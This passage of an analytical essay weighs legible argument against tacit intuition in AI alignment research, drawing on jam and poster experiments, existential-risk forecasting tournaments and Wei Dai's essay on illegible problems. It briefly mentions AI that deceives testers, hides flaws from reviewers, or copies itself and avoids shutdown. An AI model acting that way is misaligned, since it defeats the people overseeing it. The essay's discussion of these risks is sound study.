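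Other commenters thought people could compare intuitions by asking what each one predicts. In the conversation about organising tasks, B might expect the system to make the person more anxious, or to work for two weeks and then stop. B still hasn't explained the feeling, but A now knows what to watch for, and the two predictions suggest different remedies. This works well if the answer arrives in two weeks, but for AI someone has to find a prediction that can be checked early enough to matter. Ngo had been asking Yudkowsky for such a prediction.

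Van Nostrand told Kulveit that she broadly agreed with him. When writing for strangers, she relied heavily on legibility and track record. With her closest friends, she said completely unjustifiable things that seemed to point at something important, and they sometimes worked on these ideas together for months. She feared people who respond to criticism of their argument by claiming intuition and a good track record, then respond to criticism of their record by saying that past mistakes don't matter and the critic has to engage with the argument.

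Each reply can be fair by itself. An expert may be bad at explaining, and someone who has often been wrong may still have a sound argument. The problem is choosing the test afterwards. Suppose a person with no special insight has an even chance of passing each test, independently. They pass half the time if they have to name the test in advance, but three times in four if they can pick whichever turned out better. Naming the test in advance would remove that advantage, and it needn't stop anyone from relying on intuition.

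A commenter called ofer replied to Kulveit on the Effective Altruism Forum that pressure to justify oneself can be useful. When an unnoticed desire for status or power is affecting someone's judgement in high-stakes decisions, having to give reasons may help both them and onlookers decide better. This helps only if bad motives are harder to defend than good intuitions, but a clever person can often invent respectable reasons for what they want, while someone with an honest hunch may struggle to explain it. So ofer's point is strongest when the justification includes facts that others can check, such as who will control the money.

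Kulveit later became more confident, writing in a self-review of his essay that the limits to legibility were perhaps among the five most important things for an aspiring rationalist to understand deeply. He thought effective altruists' problems and stupidities might most often come from replacing an intuitive sense of values such as caring with explicit moral reasoning, which spreads because it is catchy. He blamed rationalists' problems on replacing smart intuitive judgements with legible arguments. Someone replied that Nguyen had described the same thing in general terms.

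This claim is much stronger than a gentle pushback, but the review doesn't describe a single case. By Van Nostrand's standard, it gives a critic very little to check. It also falls short of Kulveit's own standard, because he doesn't say which communities or incidents his impression comes from. Nor does he say how often he has seen the opposite mistake, where someone trusts a bad intuition because nobody asks them to defend it. He may well have seen dozens of cases, but he would have needed to list only about five for readers to judge whether legibility was to blame.

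### One disagreement under both standards

The disagreement Kulveit mentioned can serve as a test. Christiano was more hopeful than Yudkowsky that AI systems could safely do much of the alignment research, partly because he expected that people could check their work.

To meet Van Nostrand's standard, someone who agrees with Christiano might set out three claims: AI systems will produce good alignment proposals before they can overpower their developers, researchers will be able to tell the good proposals from the bad, and developers will have time to use them. The writer would give a probability and the kind of support for each claim, and say which matters most. A critic could then challenge the second claim by pointing out that security flaws sometimes survive years of expert review. The writer might answer that mathematical proofs are usually far easier to check than to find. Both are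 right, and the question becomes whether an alignment proposal is more like a proof or a security system. They may not be able to settle this in writing, because two people could accept all of these points and still give the second claim probabilities of 80% and 20%.

At this point Kulveit would have them say where those numbers come from. One LessWrong commenter thought Yudkowsky's intuitions about alignment resembled the ones people have about writing software without bugs on the first try, or about whether a plan will unfold as intended. Those intuitions are well trained, because programmers and planners see their mistakes all the time. But they are mainly about first attempts, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much people can learn before the first critical attempt. Programmers learn a lot from test runs, so their experience favours Christiano, if anything. Yudkowsky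 could answer that ordinary software doesn't try to deceive its testers. Describing the experience hasn't settled the dispute, but the dispute is now about whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, which is easier to investigate than whose taste is better.

They could also look for a prediction on which the two views differ. Suppose someone takes 100 alignment proposals, plants a serious flaw in half of them, and asks researchers to find the flaws in a tenth of the time the proposals took to write. A person with Christiano's intuition might give an 80% chance that the researchers will catch most of the flaws, and a person with Yudkowsky's might give 30%. If the researchers succeed, the odds should move towards Christiano's view by a factor of about 2.7, and if they fail, towards Yudkowsky's by a factor of 3.5.

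But the second person might also say 80%, because flaws planted by people should be much easier to find than flaws hidden by an AI that understands the subject better than its reviewers do. In that case the experiment can't separate the two views. The two people would still disagree about the flaws that a more capable system could hide, and Kulveit may be right that, for now, this comes down to taste. That question is much narrower than whether AI can help with alignment research.

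## Experiments on explaining judgements and exchanging written arguments

Kulveit warned that a norm of legibility makes people invent justifications, judge less well and give up sound intuitions. By then psychologists had spent more than thirty years testing how explaining themselves affects people's judgement, most famously in an experiment with strawberry jam.

### Giving reasons for a preference

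Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste five jams that trained experts had already ranked. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote why they had chosen their university subject. Then everyone rated the jams. The ratings of the students who hadn't explained their preferences correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For the students who had, the correlation was only 0.11.

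In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) think that people asked for their reasons notice whatever is easiest to put into words, and then adopt the opinion it implies. Their example is someone who likes a Monet but, when asked why, can think only that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject, and so decides they like it less. The person changes their mind because of a poor reason, which is slightly different from an after-the-fact justification that leaves their opinion unchanged.

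The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* disputes the popular lesson that too much thinking is bad. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have been describing what they could remember. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to show much. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had just written. The experts they were compared with were trained tasters, who had a vocabulary for subtle differences that the students lacked. So the experiment doesn't show that describing jam worsens the judgement of someone who has learned how to describe it.

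In their other study, Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students information about psychology courses and compared their choices with expert opinion, which came from students who had taken the courses. Some wrote down their reasons for wanting or not wanting to take a course. Others had to rate every piece of information by how much it affected their decision. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's. According to AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much*, a summary of the paper, rating everything had a worse effect on choices than giving reasons. Wilson and Schooler thought the rating made students distinguish less between good and bad courses. This is similar to Soares's worry that people who must put a number on every step will move each number towards the middle.

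Still, a student who disagrees with experts about jam hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson and his colleagues conceded this, so their next experiment used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They showed 43 women five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous pictures, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each poster, and the experimenter then threw the pages away. Every woman chose a poster to take home while no one was watching. Of the 21 who hadn't given reasons, 20 chose one of the paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When an experimenter telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied with their choice than the others.

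The women knew that nobody would collect their reasons, so they weren't trying to impress a reader. If the result is right, asking oneself for reasons can lead to worse choices even without an audience. But the sample is small, and only six of the women the experimenters reached had both given reasons and taken a jokey poster.

Choosing a poster is also very different from judging an AI training method. A person choosing a poster is trying to predict their own feelings, so an immediate feeling is excellent evidence. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* gives this explanation for the poster result. A researcher's feeling about a training method has no such direct link to the answer. Knowledge seems to matter too. Wilson and his colleagues report an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing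 their reasons, but knowledgeable people did not, because the reasons they thought of agreed with the views they already held. This should protect an expert's sound intuitions from bad explanations, but it would protect mistaken intuitions equally well.

### Putting a problem into words

Alignment researchers spend more of their time solving problems than choosing things they like. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) studied insight problems, in which people typically get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In one of their examples, a father dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the doctor gasps, "This child is my son!" People who assume the doctor is a man can reason for a long time without getting anywhere.

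In the first experiment, 86 students had six minutes of working time for each of six such problems. After two minutes the experimenters interrupted them. Some students spent a minute and a half writing down everything they could remember about how they had been trying to solve the problem, and the others did a crossword. The writing group solved 35.6% of the problems, and the crossword group solved 45.8%. A second experiment, with 123 students, ruled out that the crossword had helped by giving students a rest. Students who worked without interruption solved 51.2%, the crossword group 47.5% and the writing group 37.3%.

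More than half of the ten-point gap in the first experiment appeared before the interruption, when nobody had written anything yet. The students knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves, and that expectation alone may have changed how they thought. Soares said something similar about researchers who expect to publish. However, neither the early gap nor the later one was statistically significant by itself.

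One detail favours writing. On a problem about a pyramid, a few students in the writing group wrote down the correct answer without recognising it. Students in the other groups may also have thought of the answer without recognising it, but they left no record. A colleague reading along could have told the writers that they had solved the problem.

In the third experiment, thinking aloud while working lowered students' success on insight problems but had almost no effect on equally difficult problems that people can solve one step at a time. The fourth experiment repeated this with 80 students, and success fell by 35 percentage points on insight problems and less than 2 on the others. Some students also got a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong way of looking at a problem. For them, thinking aloud reduced success on both kinds, by 22 points on insight problems and 29 on step-by-step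 ones. Schooler and colleagues think the hint made students search their memories for something they had missed, even when a direct approach would have worked. If so, the harm depends on how a person is thinking as well as on the type of problem.

These last two experiments reused the three insight problems on which writing had done the most harm, so the effect on insight problems in general is probably smaller than 35 points. Other researchers have had mixed results. Kiyokawa and Dienes, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that some researchers had been wrong to report no effect. But Kiyokawa and Nagayama found in 2008 that people solved insight problems better when they explained their thoughts to someone else.

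### Harm that fades, and explanations that help

In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler gave the name "verbal overshadowing" to a similar effect on memory for faces. They showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up.

Schooler (2014) himself called this finding "sometimes difficult to replicate", and he helped to plan a large replication attempt in which laboratories followed a procedure they had registered in advance. Alogna and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that people who described the robber immediately after the video, then did another task before the line-up, were 4% less likely to identify him than people who hadn't described him. People who did the other task first and described him 20 minutes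 after the video were 16% less likely to identify him. The effect is real, but it varies a lot with timing and was smaller than the original figure in both versions.

The harm was greater when people had to judge straight after putting their judgement into words. In the poster experiment, too, people seemed to return to their original feelings after a few weeks. A researcher worried about this could write out an argument and wait a few days before deciding whether it has changed their mind. Nobody in these experiments tested that advice on a belief about technology, but following it would take little effort.

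The broadest evidence comes from *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011), which combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to compare people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Just saying whatever they were thinking made essentially no difference to how well people did (the average correlation was −0.03). People told to explain or describe their thinking did better than the silent group. Speaking usually made people slower.

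A critic of legibility would expect nearly the opposite, since being told to explain is the closer match to a demand for an argument. Having to explain makes people look for information they would otherwise have ignored. When people judged jams, this led them to features that didn't matter much, but on many tasks with a correct answer it apparently leads them to something useful.

Thinking aloud could seriously harm performance on a few kinds of task even if its average effect is close to zero. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review that accepts the near-zero average, notes some evidence that the effect depends on the task. Together, the experiments suggest that explanation is most likely to do harm when someone is stuck and needs an entirely new idea, or has a reliable feeling but no words for it, and least likely when they are checking a chain of steps. Alignment research includes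 both kinds of work. There is a reasonable case for leaving a colleague alone for a month with a half-formed idea, as Van Nostrand recommended, but it is much weaker once the idea has become a plan that other people are supposed to rely on.

### Answering to an audience

Most of these participants did not have to convince anyone. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political judgement, has investigated for decades how people are affected by expecting to justify themselves to others. In a 1987 experiment with Jae Il Kim, which Schooler and colleagues mention, people tried to predict strangers' answers on a personality test. Those who expected to defend their predictions thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately.

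Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under narrow conditions. Before people form an opinion, they have to learn that they will need to justify it. Their audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how they reached the judgement than with what it is, and they shouldn't know its views. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to move towards its view, which saves them the effort of thinking. If they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for ways to defend what they said.

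Writing about alignment often fails these tests. Authors on the Alignment Forum usually have a good idea of what their readers believe, and grant applicants can infer a funder's views from its earlier grants. Yudkowsky had been defending his position in public for years when he debated Hanson in 2008. But a researcher meets the tests almost perfectly if they agree at the start of a project to explain the result to a knowledgeable colleague whose views they don't know.

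Early research suggested that people should be held accountable for their process rather than their results, because fear of a bad result makes them defensive. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues tested this over a longer period in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for the quality of their reasoning, the accuracy of their forecasts, both, or neither. All three accountable groups did better than the group with no accountability. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and their lead grew over time.

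However, the forecasters who were held accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more usefully, so people who read their explanations became more accurate. Accountability for both reasoning and accuracy gave some of each benefit. This is probably the best experimental evidence on the central trade-off, since scores did more to improve the forecasters' own judgement and explanations did more to help other people. A community that has both can combine them. For questions about AI systems that don't exist yet, alignment researchers can demand explanations now but will have to wait for scores, so they have the method that is better for readers but worse for authors.

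### When an intuition deserves trust

If scores are unavailable, people need another way to decide whose intuition to follow. Daniel Kahneman had long documented errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others who make excellent intuitive decisions under pressure. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together and largely agreed. Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn what those cues mean. A person's confidence is a poor guide, because people feel confident whether or not these conditions hold.

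One of their examples is a group of nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a serious infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and listed the signs they were using, several of which were not in the medical literature. The nurses' tacit knowledge was reliable and could partly be written down, but doing so took interviews about actual babies. A general request for reasons would probably have produced much less useful answers.

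Kahneman and Klein also point out that people can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, without noticing where the skill ends. An alignment researcher who fine-tunes language models every week may have a well-trained sense of which runs will fail, because they see the results within hours or days. Someone who has read hundreds of safety proposals may quickly spot a familiar flaw in a new one. These skills don't necessarily carry over to judgements about systems much more capable than people, because nobody has had such feedback on those. It is therefore more useful to ask which of a person's judgements have been corrected by results, and how often, than whether they have good intuitions about AI.

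Feedback can mislead too. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century physician who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Something similar could happen in a small research field if a respected researcher feels that an approach is hopeless and newcomers therefore avoid it. The approach would produce no results, and the researcher would seem to have been right.

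Kahneman and Klein thought that simple statistical rules often do better than experts where regularities are weak, but such rules need many past cases. People can write arguments without that many cases, and although the premises come from the same limited experience as experts' judgements, others can check the arguments for mistakes.

### A tournament of written arguments

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes a tournament in which people tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran it in 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments about world events.

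From June to October, the experts and superforecasters made forecasts and wrote out their reasons. They worked alone at first, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's arguments. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Forecasts about 2100 couldn't be scored in time to award prizes, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

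After four months of argument, the superforecasters and AI experts had not changed each other's forecasts very much. In the final forecasts, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

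The institute scored many of the shorter-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress than there was. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened by the middle of 2025:

| What the question was about | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
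| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better in every row. The four results aren't independent, because rapid general progress would produce all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, while treating them as a single observation would favour it by only about 3 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, so a reader who had treated the two groups as equally good judges of AI progress should have moved towards the experts.

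That doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because someone can foresee that AI will be excellent at mathematics and still misjudge whether it will turn against people. Across all the subjects the institute scored, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship with how much existential risk they expected. So the track record did little to show whom to believe about 2100, although the organisers had hoped it would help.

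### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

One explanation for the lack of movement was that participants hadn't engaged with one another enough. The tournament covered many subjects, so a busy participant could skim the section on AI. The institute therefore brought together 22 people for a project on AI alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 who were concerned about AI were all experts in the field, and most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters.

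Participants each spent roughly 25 to 100 hours reading, writing and talking. Their task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Afterwards, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Again, neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

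Percentages make it hard to see how far apart these groups were. In odds, 20% is about 208 times as high as 0.12%. An argument that a sceptic considered ten times as likely to exist if the danger were real as if it weren't would be very strong, but it would raise their probability only to about 1.2%, which would look like no change on a chart of both groups. Bringing the sceptic close to the concerned group would take two arguments that strong and a third that doubled the odds. However, the sceptics' odds didn't rise even tenfold, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the result.

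One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The two groups disagreed mainly about things they didn't expect to learn by 2030.

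The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. When asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant way, and whether it would kill everyone.

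### Why the arguments didn't move people

A critic of legibility could explain this result by saying that the written arguments left out what divides the two groups. The concerned group's estimate may rest on a trained sense of how powerful optimisation behaves, and the sceptics' on a trained sense of how forecasts go wrong. If so, exchanging documents for eight weeks wouldn't transfer either sense. The result fits Kulveit's claim that the remaining difference is "taste".

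But the participants could say a good deal about what divided them. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so it would be extraordinary for a species as numerous and widespread as humans to go extinct within a century. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both starting points are legible, and each group could summarise the other's case well. The participants didn't have a rule for combining the two comparisons, and they didn't find one in the arguments they exchanged.

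They also disagreed about the value of theoretical arguments. The concerned group was willing to give a lot of weight to reasoning with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that it helps anyone to forecast and wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous. A better-written theoretical argument won't do much to persuade someone who discounts all such arguments. The sceptics can defend their policy, since they succeeded at forecasting events within months or a few years, where clever chains of reasoning often fail. But that success is weak evidence about how to forecast events with no precedent, and discounting theoretical arguments may have contributed to their low forecasts for AI progress.

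The projects also can't show how much written arguments influence people who are new to them. The institute picked participants for the second project because they disagreed sharply, and many had known the main arguments for years. Anyone the written case could easily persuade had probably been persuaded already, like Karnofsky after *Superintelligence*, and would have been a poor choice for a study of entrenched disagreement.

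Pride and loyalty may also have contributed to the disagreement. Some of the concerned participants worked on AI risk for a living, and the superforecasters had a reputation for measured judgement. Lerner and Tetlock's review implies that people who have already stated a view will defend it in front of an audience. The experiment had no comparison group that exchanged arguments anonymously, or that learned about the subject without first giving an estimate, so its results can't distinguish these motives from honest disagreement.

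Testing the tacit-knowledge explanation would require comparing ways of passing that knowledge on. One group of sceptics could read the concerned group's best essays, while another spent the same number of hours working with members of the concerned group on small practical problems with known answers. If the second group moved further towards the concerned group's view and also made better predictions about new AI systems, the essays would have left something out. If it moved further but predicted no better, the sceptics would probably have picked up only their companions' confidence.

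### How far experts agree about safety proposals

Alignment researchers often make smaller judgements, such as which of two projects is more promising. Baig, Joren and Benton introduced a test of this kind of judgement, called TASTE, in August 2026. It consists of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, with expert labels for which proposal in each pair is better. They estimated that a human expert would match the labels 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested matched them 60% of the time.

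Random guessing would give 50%, so the experts clearly share something that the models mostly lack. With 92 pairs, a model that was guessing would reach 60% about one time in 26, and the best of several such models would do so more often. The experts would still disagree on almost a quarter of the pairs, so an applicant whose proposal loses a close comparison may have lost because of which reviewer judged it.

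It is tempting to read 77% as a measure of how good the experts' judgement is, but agreement can't supply that. Treat a label as one more expert's opinion, and suppose that every expert independently picks the truly better proposal with probability $q$. Two of them will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

This equals 77% if $q$ is about 87% or about 13%, so experts who were right only 13% of the time would agree as often as experts who were right 87% of the time.

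Experts are unlikely to do worse than a coin toss, but they may well share habits of judgement. Suppose everyone in the field has learned the same idea of what a good proposal looks like and follows it 87% of the time. Any two of them will agree on about 77% of pairs of proposals. If the idea has nothing to do with which research ends up making AI safer, each will pick the better proposal only half the time. They might have trained with the same few people, read the same forum, or come to like proposals that are easy to explain. Economists in the 1970s would have agreed closely that a paper on surplus labour was better than one on the Big Push.

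High agreement among experts could therefore come from real tacit knowledge of research quality or from a shared fashion. An AI model trained to imitate their labels would learn whichever it was. If the experts wrote down their reasons, an outsider might be better able to tell the two apart, for example by noticing that they were all rewarding a familiar vocabulary. But the jam experiment suggests that the reasons they gave might not be the ones they had used.

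A better check would use proposals that people have already carried out. Someone could collect pairs of old projects, remove the results, and ask experts who don't already know them to choose which project worked. Comparing their choices with the results would measure at least part of the skill, which is predicting whether an experiment succeeds on the AI systems of its day. But a project can succeed completely on those systems without making a more capable system any safer.

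## 2024 to 2026: Unwritten judgement in funding, safety priorities and warnings from the labs

People can compare research proposals only once they are written, and researchers never write down many of their opinions. FAR AI, a research organisation, published *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) because many views about AI risk "exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Between March 2023 and February 2024, its interviewer asked 17 people working on AI safety how they expected AI to develop, what might go wrong, and what mistakes their field had made. The interviewer told them to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to other people.

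The interviewer found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven people accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be much like the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. One of them, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had once expected general AI to look like AlphaGo, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough, and he wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models. When the interviewer asked about the field's mistakes, some people named too much theoretical argument and others too little independent thought.

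Interviews like these are an easy way to record unwritten views, since the researcher only has to talk. Seventeen people are also enough to turn up most common opinions. If a tenth of the field holds a view, the chance that at least one of 17 randomly chosen people holds it is $1 - 0.9^{17}$, or about 83%. But FAR AI's sample wasn't random, and although many interviewees criticised MIRI, nobody from MIRI was available to reply. The interviewer also avoided the details of technical and philosophical arguments, so the interviews are a better guide to what these people believed than to whether they had good reasons.

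### Paying for work that nobody can read yet

At the end of 2024, John Wentworth, who had supplied the prediction about bacteria in the MIRI debates, published a postmortem of the alignment field. He thought most researchers were avoiding the hard problems and had settled on ones where they could make visible progress. He wanted the field to recruit people with the technical range of a physics postdoc. In his experience, people usually start making progress on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand and borrowing tools that work there.

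One reader thought that the willingness to stay confused for years with nothing to show for it was scarcer. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the theory, and nearly gave up several times. Another reader agreed but saw a problem with funding, and had no solution to it. If good work is illegible for years, funders can't easily tell whom to support, and it is hard to argue that they should support anyone.

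Someone else was wary of the examples because we remember Einstein for being right, and plenty of people may have been just as obsessed with ideas that came to nothing. Einstein was also less isolated than the story suggests. He sent more than 14,500 letters and received more than 16,200, though nobody in the discussion knew how many were about physics. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him find the geometry he needed for general relativity. So work that is years from publication can still be clear enough for a knowledgeable friend to help with.

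Suppose a funder supports 50 applicants at $80,000 a year each, and expects one of them to make a breakthrough after five years. Supporting all 50 to the end costs $20 million per breakthrough. If the funder instead reviews everyone after a year, drops 70% of those who would have failed and keeps 90% of those who would have succeeded, the expected cost falls to about $10 million per breakthrough. But if the review also drops 70% of those who would have succeeded, the cost rises to about $29 million, because the funder has paid for everyone's first year without learning who is more likely to succeed. With these figures, the review lowers the cost per breakthrough only if it keeps more than about 44% of the people who would have succeeded.

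A review that requires a publishable result after a year could easily fall below that. A review in which a specialist spends a few days with the researcher would probably do better, because the researcher would only have to provide what Einstein could have given Grossmann. The disagreement among TASTE's experts suggests that this would still be unreliable. The reader who raised the problem of survivorship preferred people who could pay for their own research or make it legible as they went. If researchers pay for their own work, funders don't have to choose among them, but the hardest problems are then left to people with savings.

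### Problems that leaders don't see

Wentworth worried about which problems researchers choose, while Wei Dai wrote about which problems leaders notice. Dai also used "legible" differently from Van Nostrand, who calls an argument legible if a stranger can check it. In Dai (2025), *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a safety problem is legible if company leaders and government policymakers understand it well enough that they probably wouldn't allow the release of an AI system while it remained unsolved. A problem could be illegible in this sense even if philosophers had written clearly about it for decades. Dai treated legible and illegible problems as separate categories for simplicity, though he knew that legibility is a matter of degree.

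His argument has five steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains open.
2. They may well release it while other problems remain open, if those are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.
3. Solving a problem that leaders understand therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to solve the others.
4. Working on an obscure problem doesn't have this drawback.
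5. Getting leaders to understand an obscure problem is almost as good as solving it, because they will then wait.

Dai concluded that researchers should prioritize explaining the obscure problems over trying to solve problems of either kind. Few people are likely to solve a problem that hardly anyone understands, and even if they did, a company would be unlikely to use the solution.

Suppose researchers will solve an obvious problem in six years and an obscure one in eight, and leaders will release a powerful system as soon as the obvious one is solved. The world will then be exposed to the obscure problem for two years. If researchers solve the obvious problem a year sooner, the exposure will grow to three years. If they convince leaders that the obscure problem is real, leaders will delay the release until year eight, and the world won't be exposed.

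Dai's account of how he came to the argument is relevant to the wider dispute about intuition. He had often said that he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, yet he felt inexplicably bad when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, an AI company, to work on alignment. The argument came to him one day as he woke up. He thought it explained that feeling and had been guiding his choice of problems all along. If so, he had been acting on a reason for years before he could state it. But he could have had the same experience if he had made up the justification afterwards, so his testimony can't settle which happened.

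He was amazed that nobody had written the argument down in the two or three decades since people began discussing AI risk seriously. The person who chose the essay for LessWrong's curated list called the argument simple and obvious, but had heard only similar points in conversations about whether to take a particular job or pursue a particular technique, never the general form. Another reader thought the core of it was in a 2023 talk by the researcher Buck Shlegeris, though finding it there took some interpretation. So people seem to have been applying the argument in conversation, one case at a time. Once Dai had written it out, readers could ask whether it was true in general, and several found the same weak point.

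### Whether leaders would wait

One commenter called this first step "the halt assumption" and noted that the US Defense Department announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would push leaders to release a system even if someone showed them that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If leaders in the example above will release in year five regardless, solving the obvious problem a year sooner means having the solution in time, while persuading them that the obscure problem exists achieves nothing by itself.

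Events in 2026 partly supported the assumption. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it had found that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So leaders do sometimes wait when a danger is as easy to grasp as an AI that can break into computers. But slowing one release is much less than halting until someone has solved the problem.

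Dai replied that even if leaders ignore some obvious problems, the argument still applies to those that would delay a release. This narrower argument holds, but it covers fewer problems, and researchers have to predict which ones would make a particular company wait. When readers asked for examples, Dai suggested that most companies would hold back a model that helped people build biological weapons or said it wanted to cause human extinction.

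Wentworth distrusted arguments that nobody should do a good thing because people will respond badly to it, though he thought this one might be right. He complained instead that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dai thought Christiano would defend the technique by saying that researchers may have to align present models before they can learn to align more capable ones. On that view, putting off the legible problems would also delay progress on the illegible ones.

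People may also have good reason to neglect some obscure problems. One commenter suspected that legible problems tend to be the more important ones, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing". This was hard to judge because the essay contained no examples. Dai had deliberately left them out because he expected most readers to misunderstand or dismiss any problem he named and then argue about that instead. He was probably right about the distraction, but he was asking readers to change their priorities for problems he hadn't described.

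A few days later he posted a list of problems he had tried to explain over the years. Some are philosophical, such as what makes a moral claim true or how anyone can tell good philosophy from bad. Others concern the people who will use AI. Enormous power gained through AI may corrupt whoever holds it, and an AI may manipulate people's values without anyone intending it to. A third group is about strategy, including how hard it is to win an AI race while taking care over safety.

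Dai said that some of the problems had become more legible over time, perhaps partly because of him. The difficulty of racing safely looks like one of them. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. That doesn't show that Dai's writing influenced them. The commenter who had raised the objection skimmed the list and wasn't persuaded. To the commenter, most of the problems seemed either already compelling or so esoteric that they could wait until there was an aligned AI to help, and hardly any seemed to have moved from one group to the other.

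As a useful check, the same commenter proposed that researchers record how long they had spent trying to describe how leaving each problem unsolved would lead to a catastrophe. Each failed attempt makes it more likely that there is no catastrophe to describe, but the effect is smaller if a real one would be hard to describe. Suppose a problem is initially as likely to be real as not, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success if the problem is real and no chance if it isn't. After ten failures, the chance that the problem is real drops to about 10%. If each attempt at a real problem has only a 2% chance of success, ten failures lower it to about 45%. Dai could reasonably say that philosophical problems are more like the second case, but then showing that he was wrong about any of them would take a great many failed attempts.

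Dai felt somewhat hopeless about making all of these problems clear to the people who matter. When a reader suggested a book about them, he agreed that one as successful as *Superintelligence* could do a lot. But he didn't feel motivated to write it, and he wondered how well a language model could turn his old posts into one. He has since discussed illegible problems in an interview with Forethought. Interviews like this one and FAR AI's require less work from the person with the ideas than writing a book does.

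### A field without a single text

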